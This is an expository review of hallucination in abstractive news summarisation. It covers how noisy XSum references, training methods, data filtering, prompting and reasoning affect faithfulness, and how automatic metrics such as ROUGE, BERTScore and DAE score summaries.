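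One of their examples is an article about Cheltenham Town signing a player called Graham. In the reference summary, he is "striker Brian Graham" and joins on a free transfer, but the article doesn't mention his first name, his position or a free transfer. A fine-tuned BART generated "midfielder Scott Graham" and described the move as a loan until the end of the season.

If BART fills gaps with the most frequent value, common positions should be even more common in its summaries than in the training references. King and colleagues checked this and found that they were. BART also sometimes wrote rarer positions, which the researchers attribute to accidental associations between articles and references.

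They also wrote a three-sentence article about a fatal fire and made nine versions of it, using three made-up places and three types of building. All nine of BART's summaries hallucinated the location, although the article named one, and eight mentioned arrests or people in hospital. The test is small, but it suggests that BART had learned what reports of fires usually contain and added it regardless of the article.

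### Unsupported words come late in training

If training on these references teaches a model to guess, errors should increase during training. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) had expected the opposite. They saved BART and PEGASUS at ten points during fine-tuning and used each version to summarise the same 800 articles.

At the start, the models copied heavily. On XSum, BART reached the references' level of rewording after only 10% of its training and PEGASUS after about 30%, and both then stayed there. BART's ROUGE score for single words went on rising, from 41.9 at that point to 44.7 at the end, and the share of unfaithful summaries rose too. More rewording cannot explain those later errors, because the amount of rewording had levelled off. On CNN/DailyMail, by contrast, errors and rewording rose together. (The error rates come from Goyal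 and Durrett's automatic detector, not from human readers.)

The probabilities of single words show the same order. For an XSum article about a suspect package at an office in Belfast, BART learned early to give a high probability to "package", which is in the article. The reference summary also contains "Party", which the article does not support, and BART learned that word later and with less confidence. Goyal and colleagues found that unsupported words generally had lower probabilities than supported ones throughout training.

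When the article determines what a word should be, the loss on that word can fall almost to zero. But in the contract example, the loss on the contract length can never average less than 1.03, however long the training lasts. A word whose loss is still high late in training is therefore more likely to be one the model could not have got from the article.

Models trained on CNN/DailyMail, by contrast, never became as abstractive as the references, apparently because they mainly fitted the many references that copy heavily. Even a BART model that had learned to reword from training on XSum went back to copying after a little training on CNN/DailyMail.

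### Leaving high-loss words out of training

Kang and Hashimoto (2020) had earlier proposed loss truncation in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*. The method averages the loss over each reference and ignores the references with the highest averages. Goyal and colleagues compared it with a version that ignores individual words. They trained BART on XSum normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 ignoring the half of the references, or the half of the words, with the highest loss.

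Ignoring words lowered the detector's error rate, with about the same ROUGE and no more copying than in ordinary training. Ignoring whole references did not help. The researchers think this is because errors are local, perhaps three or four words in a summary of 20. If four unsupported words have a loss of 3 each and the other 16 have a loss of 0.5 each, the average is 1.0, the same as for a fully supported but unusually worded reference with a loss of 1.0 on every word.

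The paper's example of the word version is a reference summary about the rugby player "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" agreeing a new two-year deal with "the Championship club until 2018". The article gives his surname but not his first name, his position, the division or the year. Once truncation began, training excluded "Jack", "Championship", "until", "2018" and the first part of "flanker".

The method kept the second part of "flanker", because "er" is easy to predict after "flank". It ignored "two", which the researchers count as unsupported, although Lam says in the article that "two more years takes me up to 30". At one stage it also ignored "Bristol", which is in the article. A high loss is thus only a rough sign that a word lacks support. The cut-off also removes half of all words, while King and colleagues judged only about 18% of the words in 20 XSum references to be unsupported.

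The contract example also suggests that the method works less well against predictable additions than against surprising ones. With the best possible probabilities, the loss is 0.69 for "two", 1.20 for "three" and 1.61 for "one". A cut-off of 1.0 would remove the two rarer lengths and keep "two", and further training would then make "two" even more probable.

### Masking words that a detector marks

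Goyal and Durrett chose the words to ignore with their detector, DAE, which they had trained on human labels. It judges whether the article supports each grammatical link between two words of a summary. They changed the loss to

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -M_t \log P(w_t^*),$$

where $M_t$ is 0 for a word that DAE marks as unsupported and 1 for any other word. In 2021 they used this loss to train BART on 50,000 XSum examples and compared the result with ordinary training and with loss truncation on whole references.

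| Training | Words DAE marked in the summaries | Summaries with an error, according to DAE | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4 |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1 |
| Masking | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5 |

Only the human ratings are independent evidence, because a model that has learned to avoid what DAE marks as unfaithful will score well on DAE whether or not DAE is right. Seven crowd workers judged each model's summaries of 50 articles, and the human rating is the average percentage of "faithful" votes. A gain of nine points on 50 articles is encouraging but not very precise. Part of the gain may also come from extra copying, which Ladhak and colleagues later found with this method on Gigaword.

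In a test on human-labelled summaries, DAE found 84% of the unsupported words, but 38% of the words it marked were not errors. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the researchers chose this version of the detector for its results on the same test data. All three summarisers also started from a BART that had already been fine-tuned on XSum in the ordinary way. Masking therefore had to undo what the model had already learned from the unmasked references, and it might do more for a model that never saw them.

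Masking also stops rewarding the model for guessing a detail, but doesn't teach it to leave the detail out. If training ignores "two-year" in "signed a two-year contract", the model still learns to write "contract" after "signed a two-year", and it isn't trained to write "signed a contract". Guo and colleagues also expect problems from ignoring isolated words, because a Transformer processes every word in context, so they prefer to remove the whole article-summary pair.

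Cao and colleagues trained BART with a negative reward for each entity in XSum's references that their classifier labelled non-factual. Journalists presumably got most of these entities right, so the classifier must often have flagged details that were true but hard to predict.

The stronger of two penalties reduced the share of entities in BART's summaries that did not occur in the article from 42.0% to 32.8%. The share of novel two-word sequences hardly changed (from 74.5% to 74.1%), so the model was not simply copying more. Loss truncation that dropped 70% of the data lowered the entity share only to 40.6%. But on the DAE metric, loss truncation achieved about two thirds of the penalty's improvement, so the size of the penalty's advantage depends on the metric.

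### Noisier references raise the usual score

Cao and colleagues also varied the share of bad references. They called a training pair clean if every entity in its reference occurred in the article, and noisy otherwise. They trained BART on sets of 50,000 pairs that ranged from all clean to all noisy, and on one set of 100,000 noisy pairs. As the share of noisy pairs grew, fewer of the entities in BART's summaries were factual, while ROUGE went up. PEGASUS showed a similar pattern.

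Unlike the comparison of XSum with CNN/DailyMail, this is close to a controlled experiment on noise, because the architecture, the broadcaster and the size of the training set stay the same. However, the researchers used their own classifier to judge the entities. The sets also differ in more than their noise, since clean XSum pairs tend to have longer articles and fewer names in the reference summary.

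ROUGE rises because the test references contain the same kinds of additions as the noisy training references. In the contract example, a model that always writes "two-year" matches half the references on that word, while a model that omits the length matches none and gets no credit for being faithful. Kang and Hashimoto, whose method barely improved ROUGE, likewise argued that such scores encourage models to imitate the data, "including invalid and hallucinated examples". A team that picks its model by ROUGE may therefore pick one that guesses more.

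King and colleagues saw the reverse effect when they tried to stop BART from adding unsupported words. They changed how the model searches for a summary, without changing its training. Their program, Pinocchio, rejects a candidate word when signs suggest the article does not support it, for example when the model's probability is spread over many alternatives. If no acceptable word is left, the program goes back a step, and if it backtracks too many times, it produces no summary.

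On XSum, annotators gave the top mark for consistency to 42% of Pinocchio's summaries and 29% of BART's. On the articles that Pinocchio summarized, its ROUGE-1 score was 43.1, against 44.2 for BART. However, much of the improvement in consistency came from producing no summary for some articles. In the annotated sample, Pinocchio wrote 211 summaries and BART wrote 282, so about 89 of Pinocchio's summaries and 81 of BART's were fully consistent.

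### Filtering out whole pairs

Removing a training pair is simpler than changing the loss. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes a filter that Nan and colleagues proposed in 2021. A program finds the named entities in each reference summary, and researchers can then discard pairs whose references name something missing from the article.

Guo and colleagues tried to catch other errors too by combining three automatic metrics in the way described earlier, and kept 58% of XSum's training pairs. In 2022 they fine-tuned the smaller version of BART on this selection, on all the pairs, and on a random subset of the same size. Higher scores are better in every column, so −2.38 is better than −2.45.

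| Training pairs from XSum | BERTScore against the article | BARTScore | DAE | ROUGE for two-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.894 | −2.45 | 0.420 | 21.8 |
| Random 58% | 0.897 | −2.39 | 0.413 | 20.3 |
| Filtered 58% | 0.898 | −2.38 | 0.447 | 21.5 |

The gains from filtering are small. They were measured with the same three metrics that selected the data, and no human readers checked them. Training on the random subset produced most of the improvement on BERTScore and BARTScore, even though its references were presumably as bad as those in the full set. Filtering clearly helped only on DAE.

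The random subset's gains are more likely to come from shorter training than from removing bad references. A smaller dataset usually means fewer training steps, and Goyal and colleagues found that models learn to produce unsupported content late in training. Guo and colleagues take the gains as further evidence that bad references do harm, but this does not follow if the share of bad references stayed the same.

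In 2022, Aharoni and colleagues obtained a similar result on XL-Sum, the other BBC collection, with a much larger model, mT5-XXL. They used their entailment model both to filter the training pairs and to score the summaries. For models selected by ROUGE, the average score over 45 languages was 64.4 after training on all pairs, 69.6 on a random subset and 72.2 on the filtered pairs. Training on a subset of references that shared the most wording with their articles gave 67.4, so at least by this measure, choosing references that the article supports worked better than choosing references that copy more.

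This study did have human readers judge summaries of 100 articles in each language. It also compared stopping training at the version with the best ROUGE score with stopping at the one with the best entailment score. The table gives the share of summaries that their articles fully supported.

| Training | Stopped at best ROUGE | Stopped at best entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 44% | 47% |
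| Filtered pairs | 46% | 52% |
| All pairs, each labelled as entailed or not | 49% | 47% |

(In the last method, the model learns from every pair but sees a marker that gives the entailment model's verdict. At test time the marker always asks for an entailed summary.)

Filtering alone added two points, stopping earlier alone added three, and doing both added eight. When trained on all pairs, the model reached its best entailment score after 3,600 steps and its best ROUGE score after 15,000. The filtered model's summaries averaged 87% of the reference's length instead of 93%, so a little of the gain may be because they contain less information.

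The readers found only 31% of the references fully supported, so even the model with ordinary training was more faithful than its training targets. The rule that King and colleagues worked out may explain why. If a detail missing from the article, such as a first name, has many possible values, no single value may be more probable than leaving it out. The model then omits a detail that the journalist included.

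### Training language models against marked errors

The experiments so far used journalists' reference summaries as training targets. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) replaced them with summaries by four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models summarized news articles from XSum and CNN/DailyMail and chat dialogues from SAMSum. GPT-4o marked the unfaithful spans in about 112,000 of these summaries. The researchers then trained the models to imitate the summaries without marked spans and to avoid the marked words in the others.

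They compared three ways of doing this. For a marked word to which the model gives probability $p$, the methods work as follows:

- Gradient ascent adds $\epsilon \log p$ to the loss, where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the marked errors.
- Unlikelihood training adds $-\epsilon \log(1-p)$.
- Task vector negation does not change the loss. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second copy's.

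Gradient ascent worked only with a very small $\epsilon$, and larger values left the model unable to write coherent text. The formulas suggest that this happens because $\log p$ falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so training can always lower the loss by pushing the word's probability down further. The unlikelihood term approaches zero instead, so training gains little by making an already improbable word less probable. Unlikelihood training was also the most stable method in practice.

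For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on XSum articles, task vector negation raised AlignScore from 0.906, the score of a model fine-tuned only on the faithful summaries, to 0.935. AlignScore is an automatic metric that runs from 0 to 1. G-Eval, a second metric, also improved with all three methods, but it uses GPT-4o, which had labelled the training data. BARTScore mostly fell. Huang and colleagues doubt that BARTScore suits models trained to lower the probability of particular words, but without human ratings it is hard to know which metric to believe.

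### What remains after cleaning

None of these methods came close to eliminating the errors. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, 48% of the best model's summaries were not fully supported by their articles, and human readers rated Goyal and Durrett's masked model below 50.

Imperfect filters explain some of the remaining errors, but errors also remained in a stricter test. *Entity-based SpanCopy* (2022) reports results for PEGASUS fine-tuned on only the 42,481 XSum pairs in which every entity in the reference occurs in the article. On test articles filtered in the same way, 77.3% of the entities in the model's summaries occurred in the article, compared with 41.2% after training and testing on the full dataset. Training on clean references therefore seems to reduce the share of entities missing from the article by more than half, although the two figures come from different test articles.

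The other 22.7% may not all be errors, because the program that compares names can count a correct inference as missing. In one example, PEGASUS places a statue in Hampshire when the article mentions only Portsmouth, which is in Hampshire. But pretraining may also supply names that fine-tuning did not. When Cao and colleagues trained BART and PEGASUS on the same 50,000 clean pairs, their classifier labeled 92% of BART's entities and 85% of PEGASUS's as factual. They suggest that PEGASUS's much larger pretraining corpus explains the difference, but did not test this.

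Bad references can also limit the benefit of improving the model. *Entity-based SpanCopy* adds a component to PEGASUS that copies whole entities from the article. On the same filtered XSum pairs, this component raised the share of summary entities found in the article by 7 points, to 84.3%. On the full dataset, where most entities in the references are missing from the article, it raised this share by less than 1 point.

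## Summaries by prompted language models

A prompted model can summarise XSum articles from an instruction alone, without training on the reference summaries, so comparing it with a fine-tuned model is a good test of whether those references cause the errors. If they are the main cause, the prompted model should make far fewer errors than the fine-tuned model on XSum, but only slightly fewer on CNN/DailyMail, where the articles support most of the references.

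### Human ratings on the same articles

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) compared ten language models with two fine-tuned summarisers and the reference summaries. They took 100 articles from each of the CNN/DailyMail and XSum validation sets and asked the models to summarise the CNN/DailyMail articles in three sentences and the XSum articles in one. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful.

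The table shows the average share of "faithful" votes. Ada, Curie and Davinci are versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with *instruction tuning*, which is further training to follow instructions on many kinds of tasks. BRIO is a fine-tuned model that had the best published results on both datasets in 2022.

| Text | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| References | 84% | 37% |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned | 97% | 57% |
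| BRIO, fine-tuned | 94% | 58% |
| Ada, prompted | 88% | 81% |
| Curie, prompted | 97% | 96% |
| Davinci, prompted | 99% | 97% |

Davinci scored 40 points higher than PEGASUS on XSum but only 2 points higher on CNN/DailyMail, much as the dataset explanation predicts. The result also shows that XSum's articles, even without their first sentence, contain enough information for a faithful one-sentence summary.

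Comparing fine-tuned and prompted models can't show which feature of the XSum references causes unfaithful summaries. Fine-tuning on XSum trains a model both to add facts and to reword heavily, while a model given only an instruction isn't trained to do either.

### Adding XSum examples to the prompt

Zhang and colleagues also put five articles with their reference summaries in the prompt, before the article to summarise. This "five-shot" prompting shows the model what the references look like without changing its weights. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on XSum with and without the examples.

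| Model | CNN/DailyMail, instruction only | CNN/DailyMail, five examples | XSum, instruction only | XSum, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 29% | 97% | 77% | 75% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 76% | 99% | 80% | 69% |
| Ada | 88% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Curie | 97% | 96% | 96% | 85% |
| Davinci | 99% | 98% | 97% | 77% |

XSum examples in the prompt made all five models less faithful, although the drop for the smaller GPT-3 model is too small to mean much. CNN/DailyMail examples barely affected Curie and Davinci but greatly helped the two GPT-3 models without instruction tuning, which often ignored instructions given without examples. For the larger of these two models, CNN/DailyMail examples raised faithfulness by 23 points and XSum examples lowered it by 11.

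This is stronger evidence than the comparison with PEGASUS, because only the prompt changes while the model and articles stay the same. Davinci's coherence rating on XSum rose from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5 with the examples, so simple confusion does not explain why its summaries became less reliable.

Examples in the prompt can also improve faithfulness outside news summarisation. In *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023), GPT-3.5 summarised web documents for fact-checking, and adding examples raised the share of summaries with the top faithfulness rating from 66.0% to 82.5%.

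The 20-point drop for Davinci may overstate the effect of typical XSum references. To fit five examples into the prompt, Zhang and colleagues looked for articles of only 50 to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), and references for very short XSum articles are especially likely to add information. The examples demonstrate XSum's wording as well as its additions, so Davinci may have made some of its new errors because it reworded more, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure copying in this experiment.

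### Why readers and ROUGE disagree

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, asked readers whether they preferred summaries by GPT-3, BRIO or T0. They used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022, which were unlikely to be included in GPT-3's training data. The GPT-3 model was the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. T0 is also a prompted model, but it had been trained on many tasks, with both CNN/DailyMail and XSum among its training data.

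Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst. Goyal and colleagues let them decide what "best" meant but told them to check the facts and mark down false summaries. The table shows how often a majority picked each system.

| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
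| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

BRIO ranked second on CNN articles but last on BBC articles, where readers often complained of misleading or incorrect information. This was partly due to the test setup. The BBC articles still had their first sentence, which XSum removes, and BRIO produced obvious failures on about 30% of them, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". Goyal and colleagues looked for a better candidate among BRIO's other outputs. If they found none, they deleted the article's first sentence and ran the model again, which often produced false statements.

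The ranking was reversed on ROUGE. Goyal and colleagues scored the systems on 500 test articles from each source using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

| System | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 31.4 | 39.2 | 41.0 |
| T0 | 28.5 | 34.0 | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 20.6 |

Researchers had generally treated a five-point difference as large enough to reflect human preferences. GPT-3 trailed BRIO by 7 points on CNN and 20 on XSum, yet readers preferred GPT-3's summaries of articles from both CNN and the BBC.

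ROUGE gives higher scores to summaries that more closely resemble the reference. BRIO was trained on hundreds of thousands of references, so it had learned their length, their phrasing and which facts journalists tend to put first. GPT-3 was told only how many sentences to write. On the BBC articles, its sentences averaged 28 words, compared with 20 for BRIO and about 23 for XSum's references.

T0's scores support this explanation. T0 beat GPT-3 on the three sources in the table, all of which were in T0's training data. GPT-3 scored slightly higher on Newsroom (22.2 against 21.4), which was not in T0's training data.

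Unsupported details in the references probably account for much of the extra gap on XSum, because a model that guesses such details will sometimes match them, and a faithful model won't include them. Among the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, those with higher ROUGE-L on XSum tended to be slightly less faithful. When they replaced the references with summaries by freelance writers, systems with higher ROUGE-L tended to be more faithful.

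### Size, memory and copying

The prompted models also differ from PEGASUS and BRIO in ways unrelated to the references. Most are much larger, though size alone does not explain their advantage. Ada, which Zhang and colleagues estimate has 350 million parameters, is smaller than PEGASUS but scored 24 points higher on XSum. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without instruction tuning did no better than Ada.

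Instruction tuning is harder to rule out as an explanation, because OpenAI had not published the full details. The tuning may have used good summaries or human feedback that rewarded faithful ones. Some of Davinci's 40-point lead over PEGASUS could therefore come from better training rather than from avoiding XSum's references. This objection does not apply to the five-shot result, which compares Davinci with itself.

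The models may also have seen the test articles in training. This would matter more if they had to reproduce the references, but here memorization could just as easily lower their faithfulness ratings. A model that had memorized an XSum introduction might add a first name missing from the article, and a reader with only the article would mark it as unsupported. GPT-3's low ROUGE scores on XSum also suggest that it was not reproducing memorized introductions.

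Copying is a more serious confound. On the BBC articles, 42% of the two-word sequences in GPT-3's summaries were novel, compared with 61% for BRIO and 67% for T0. GPT-3's figure on CNN articles was 41%, so its BBC summaries were hardly more abstractive.

In the example about the school campus, GPT-3 wrote that the campus "is facing another delay", a phrase copied from the article. T0 called the campus Northern Ireland's biggest ever school-building project, a description that does not appear in the excerpt that Goyal and colleagues print.

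Extra copying is unlikely to explain the whole 40-point difference in faithfulness. Even Dreyer and colleagues' strongest reward for copying made BART's XSum summaries only about 8 points more faithful, though the comparison is rough because their readers and articles were different.

The freelance writers in Zhang and colleagues' study also reworded articles without making many errors. Six of them summarised 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words, this time with XSum's first sentences restored. Their summaries had a density (the average length of the copied run that a word belongs to) of 2.1, compared with 12.1 for Davinci summaries of the same length. When crowd workers judged a sample of the freelancers' summaries, 93% of their votes were still "faithful".

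### Current models and human writers

Newer models still reuse more of the source than people do, but the difference can be small. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) had five open-weight models write short summaries of 35,621 scientific abstracts, with five examples in the prompt. The human summaries came from annotated bibliographies, in which researchers describe the papers they cite, usually in one sentence.

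| Writer | Novel single words | Novel two-word runs | Novel trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 46% | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 4 | 40% | 82% | 93% |
| gpt-oss | 39% | 81% | 93% |
| Qwen3 | 38% | 81% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 | 35% | 77% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 74% | 88% |

The models are more extractive than researchers, as Lyu and Ke conclude, but they are close to XSum's references, in which Goyal and colleagues found that 82% of two-word sequences were new. An abstract of about 190 words offers fewer phrases to match than a news article, which raises all the novelty figures. The researchers who wrote the bibliographies may also have read the whole paper, so some of their new words may add information from outside the abstract rather than reword it. Lyu and Ke did not measure faithfulness.

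Whether people or models write more faithful summaries depends on what counts as a human summary. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) collected articles published after GPT-4's training data ended and had annotators count the sentences with hallucinations in 50 summaries of each kind. For single news articles, with references taken from the Daily Mail's website, the annotators found 8 such sentences in GPT-4's summaries and 13 in the references. For groups of news articles, they found 5 in GPT-4's summaries and 62 in the references. Of the hallucinations in those 62 sentences, 73% were extrinsic, so many may have been true background that an editor had added.

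*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reached the opposite result in 2026. Three annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, informativeness, coherence and conciseness without knowing who had written it. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than humans on coherence. The human advantage on faithfulness and informativeness grew when the human summaries were newly written, so that no model could have seen them.

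The disagreement may come from differences in the texts used rather than from models becoming less faithful between 2023 and 2026. The later study covers Chinese novels, popular science, groups of news articles, scientific talks and European Union law, but neither XSum nor CNN/DailyMail. Many of these sources are long or difficult, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes. The reference summaries also differ. XSum's 37% comes from treating the opening sentence of a news report as a summary of the rest. The 93% for freelancers who were asked to summarise is a better guide to what people can do.

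### Reasoning before summarising

Many recent models produce intermediate text, or "reason", before they answer. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) tested whether this helps summarization, using 100 documents from each of eight datasets, including CNN/DailyMail but not XSum. They ran GPT-4.1 with a plain instruction and with eight prompting strategies, and compared it with o1, o3 and GPT-5, which reason internally.

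In a smaller human evaluation of five systems, GPT-5 had the highest faithfulness rating, at 4.42 out of 5, and was also rated the most complete and the least concise. The lowest faithfulness rating, 3.98, went to GPT-4.1 when it first extracted important sentences and then used them to write a summary, so extracting evidence first does not guarantee a faithful summary.

This does not show that reasoning made GPT-5 more faithful, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in many other ways. Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is a better test. As Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning setting, its scores on two automatic faithfulness metrics, AlignScore and SummaC, fell on all three datasets they tried. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the model "over-thinks" and fills gaps in the source.

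The same test on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no clear pattern. On CNN/DailyMail, AlignScore was 0.49 without reasoning, 0.62 with a reasoning budget of 256 tokens and 0.53 with 1,024. On scientific papers, the largest budget gave the lowest AlignScore but the highest SummaC score. Extra reasoning does not reliably make summaries more faithful, but it is hard to conclude more without human ratings at each setting.

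The reasoning models may also score well partly because they copy from the source text. Yuan and Zhang found that these models' summaries were relatively extractive, and across the other methods, more abstractive summaries had lower SummaC scores. As with older systems, that pattern may be partly due to metrics that favour copied wording.

### How often recent systems are wrong

Published error rates for recent models vary greatly with the choice of articles and the unit of counting. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, reanalysed *FaithBench*'s 750 human-labelled summaries from ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By majority label, 53% contained an unwanted hallucination and only 27% were fully consistent with the source. *FaithBench* uses deliberately hard passages, so these rates do not represent performance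 on ordinary articles.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of news summaries in everyday products. In February and March 2026, the researchers opened 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets in three browsers and used each browser's own summary function. GPT-5.5 checked every summary sentence against the article. Its labels matched theirs 94% of the time on 880 sentences that people also labelled.

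| Browser | Sentences supported | Contradicted | Not verifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge (Copilot) | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Google Chrome (Gemini) | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

The summaries in the human-checked sample averaged about ten sentences, and a single unsupported detail excludes a summary from the last column. Edge could therefore have the lowest rate of unsupported sentences and still produce fewer flawless summaries than Comet. The sentence rates, which average 17% unsupported, are the relevant ones for comparison with XSum's one-sentence summaries.

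Unverifiable sentences outnumbered contradicted ones by about six to one, so prompted models still add material. But the additions seem milder than those of the early XSum models. Xia and colleagues read a sample and found mostly imprecise wording and background that tended to be true. They estimate that invented claims made up about 5% of the inaccuracies, or less than 1% of all sentences.

Some of the unverifiable material may have come from the live web pages rather than from the models. The browsers read the live page, while GPT-5.5 usually checked the summary against article text from a news archive. Details from a caption or later update that appeared only on the live page would have counted as unsupported.

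## How automatic metrics score a summary and how well they agree with people

Many experiments on faithfulness relied on automatic *metrics*, programs that score summaries, because having people read the summaries is slow and expensive. Most metrics from before 2023 count shared words, measure how similar the words are, test whether the article entails the summary, or generate questions and compare the answers.

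The Cardiff footbridge can show how each family works. The article reports cracks in two supports, a closure on Monday evening and 13 weeks of repairs. Suppose its reference summary is "A Cardiff footbridge that opened in 1962 has closed for repairs", and a model writes:

> A Cardiff footbridge that opened in 1962 has closed after a lorry hit it.

The year is true but does not appear in the article, and the lorry is invented. One faithful summary is "Pedestrians in Cardiff have lost a river crossing for three months because of structural damage."

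### Word overlap

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share. Precision $P$ is the share of the summary's words that match the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that match the summary, and the usual score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The lorry summary has 14 words, the reference has 11, and they share nine. Precision is therefore 9/14, recall is 9/11 and $F_1$ is 0.72. The faithful summary shares only four words with the reference and scores 0.31.

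The unsupported year helps the false summary score higher, just as guessed contract lengths raised ROUGE in the earlier example. Without "that opened in 1962", the lorry sentence would score only 0.48.

Real XSum summaries show the same weakness. In Maynez and colleagues' study, the Pointer-Generator's summary claimed that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor of London. It had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7 out of 100, well above that model's average of 30.0. In a CNN/DailyMail example from Durmus and colleagues, the reference says an Indian and Nepalese team launched a rescue mission after an earthquake, while the model's sentence says the earthquake killed the team. That sentence overlapped with the reference about as much as faithful sentences did.

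If a metric compares the summary with the article instead of the reference, a summary no longer scores higher for matching details the reference added, but it does score higher for copying the article's words. In the footbridge example, 43% of the words in the lorry summary appear in the article, compared with 33% for the faithful summary and 100% for the false sentence about Councillor Reed.

### Similar words

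Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity. BERT represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For a summary $S$ and a comparison text $A$, precision is

$$P = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max_{a \in A} \cos(s, a).$$

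To compute precision, BERTScore finds the closest match in the comparison text for each word in the summary and averages the similarities. To compute recall, it does the same for each word in the comparison text. BERTScore's developers tested it on translations and image captions, comparing each text with a human reference. Researchers who study faithfulness often compare the summary with the article instead.

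BERTScore can give credit for rewording, because "damage" may be close to "cracks". But "lorry" may be just as close to "bus", which is in the article. The metric does not check whether the matched words are related to each other in the same way in both texts, and because it averages over words, a single error barely changes the score. If "lorry" had a similarity of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the precision of the 14-word summary would fall by only 0.014.

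Durmus and colleagues quote an XSum sentence about Northern Irish trees in a Welsh list of the year's best trees. The closest sentence in the article is about a rare British poplar, and the pair has a BERTScore of 83%. This is less impressive than it sounds because BERTScores usually fall within a narrow range. BERTScore's developers therefore offer a rescaled version in which random pairs of sentences score about zero.

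### Entailment

An entailment metric uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the article entails the summary. This probability should be close to zero for the lorry summary. But general entailment models learn from pairs of short texts, in which shared words often indicate entailment, and they may also rely on shared words when scoring summaries. In one of Durmus and colleagues' examples, the article says that hospital staff in Wrexham were under pressure as ambulances waited outside. The summary says that inspectors had rated a ward "inadequate", and the classifier put the probability of entailment at 73%.

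Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a classifier specifically for summaries, called FactCC. They produced its training data by rule:

1. A program picks a random sentence from a CNN/DailyMail article.
2. It keeps the sentence as it is, or paraphrases it by translating it into another language and back. Both versions count as correct.
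3. It makes incorrect versions by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not".
4. It duplicates or deletes a few random words, so that the classifier learns to tolerate clumsy text.

This gave about a million examples for fine-tuning BERT. The researchers justified the method by saying that summarisers at the time mostly paraphrased single sentences and short passages, which was true of models trained on CNN/DailyMail but not of those trained on XSum.

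The swapped names and numbers also come from the same article, so FactCC learns to catch errors such as crediting Councillor Reed with the engineers' work. It isn't trained on false sentences that add details missing from the article, such as the lorry, or on correct sentences as heavily reworded as "lost a river crossing".

*Just ClozE!* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested FactCC and other metrics on reference summaries and unrelated random text. On CNN/DailyMail, FactCC gave the references an average of 44 out of 100 and the random text 22. On XSum, it gave the references 22 and the random text 24. XSum's references contain many details that aren't in the articles, which could partly explain their low score, but no other metric in the test scored the random text higher than the references.

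Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, divided the problem into smaller parts. Their metric, an early version of DAE, judges each grammatical link (*dependency arc*) in a summary separately, such as "lorry" as the subject of "hit". A model estimates the probability $p(d)$ that the article supports each arc $d$, and the score is the average over the set of arcs $D$:

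$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} p(d).$$

The lorry summary has about seven such arcs. The article supports two of them, linking "Cardiff" to "footbridge" and "footbridge" to "closed", so perfect judgments would give an average score of 2/7, or 0.29. But a seven-arc summary with one wrong arc would still score 0.86. The researchers define a sentence as unfaithful if even one arc is unsupported, but using the lowest arc score instead of the average gave very unstable results.

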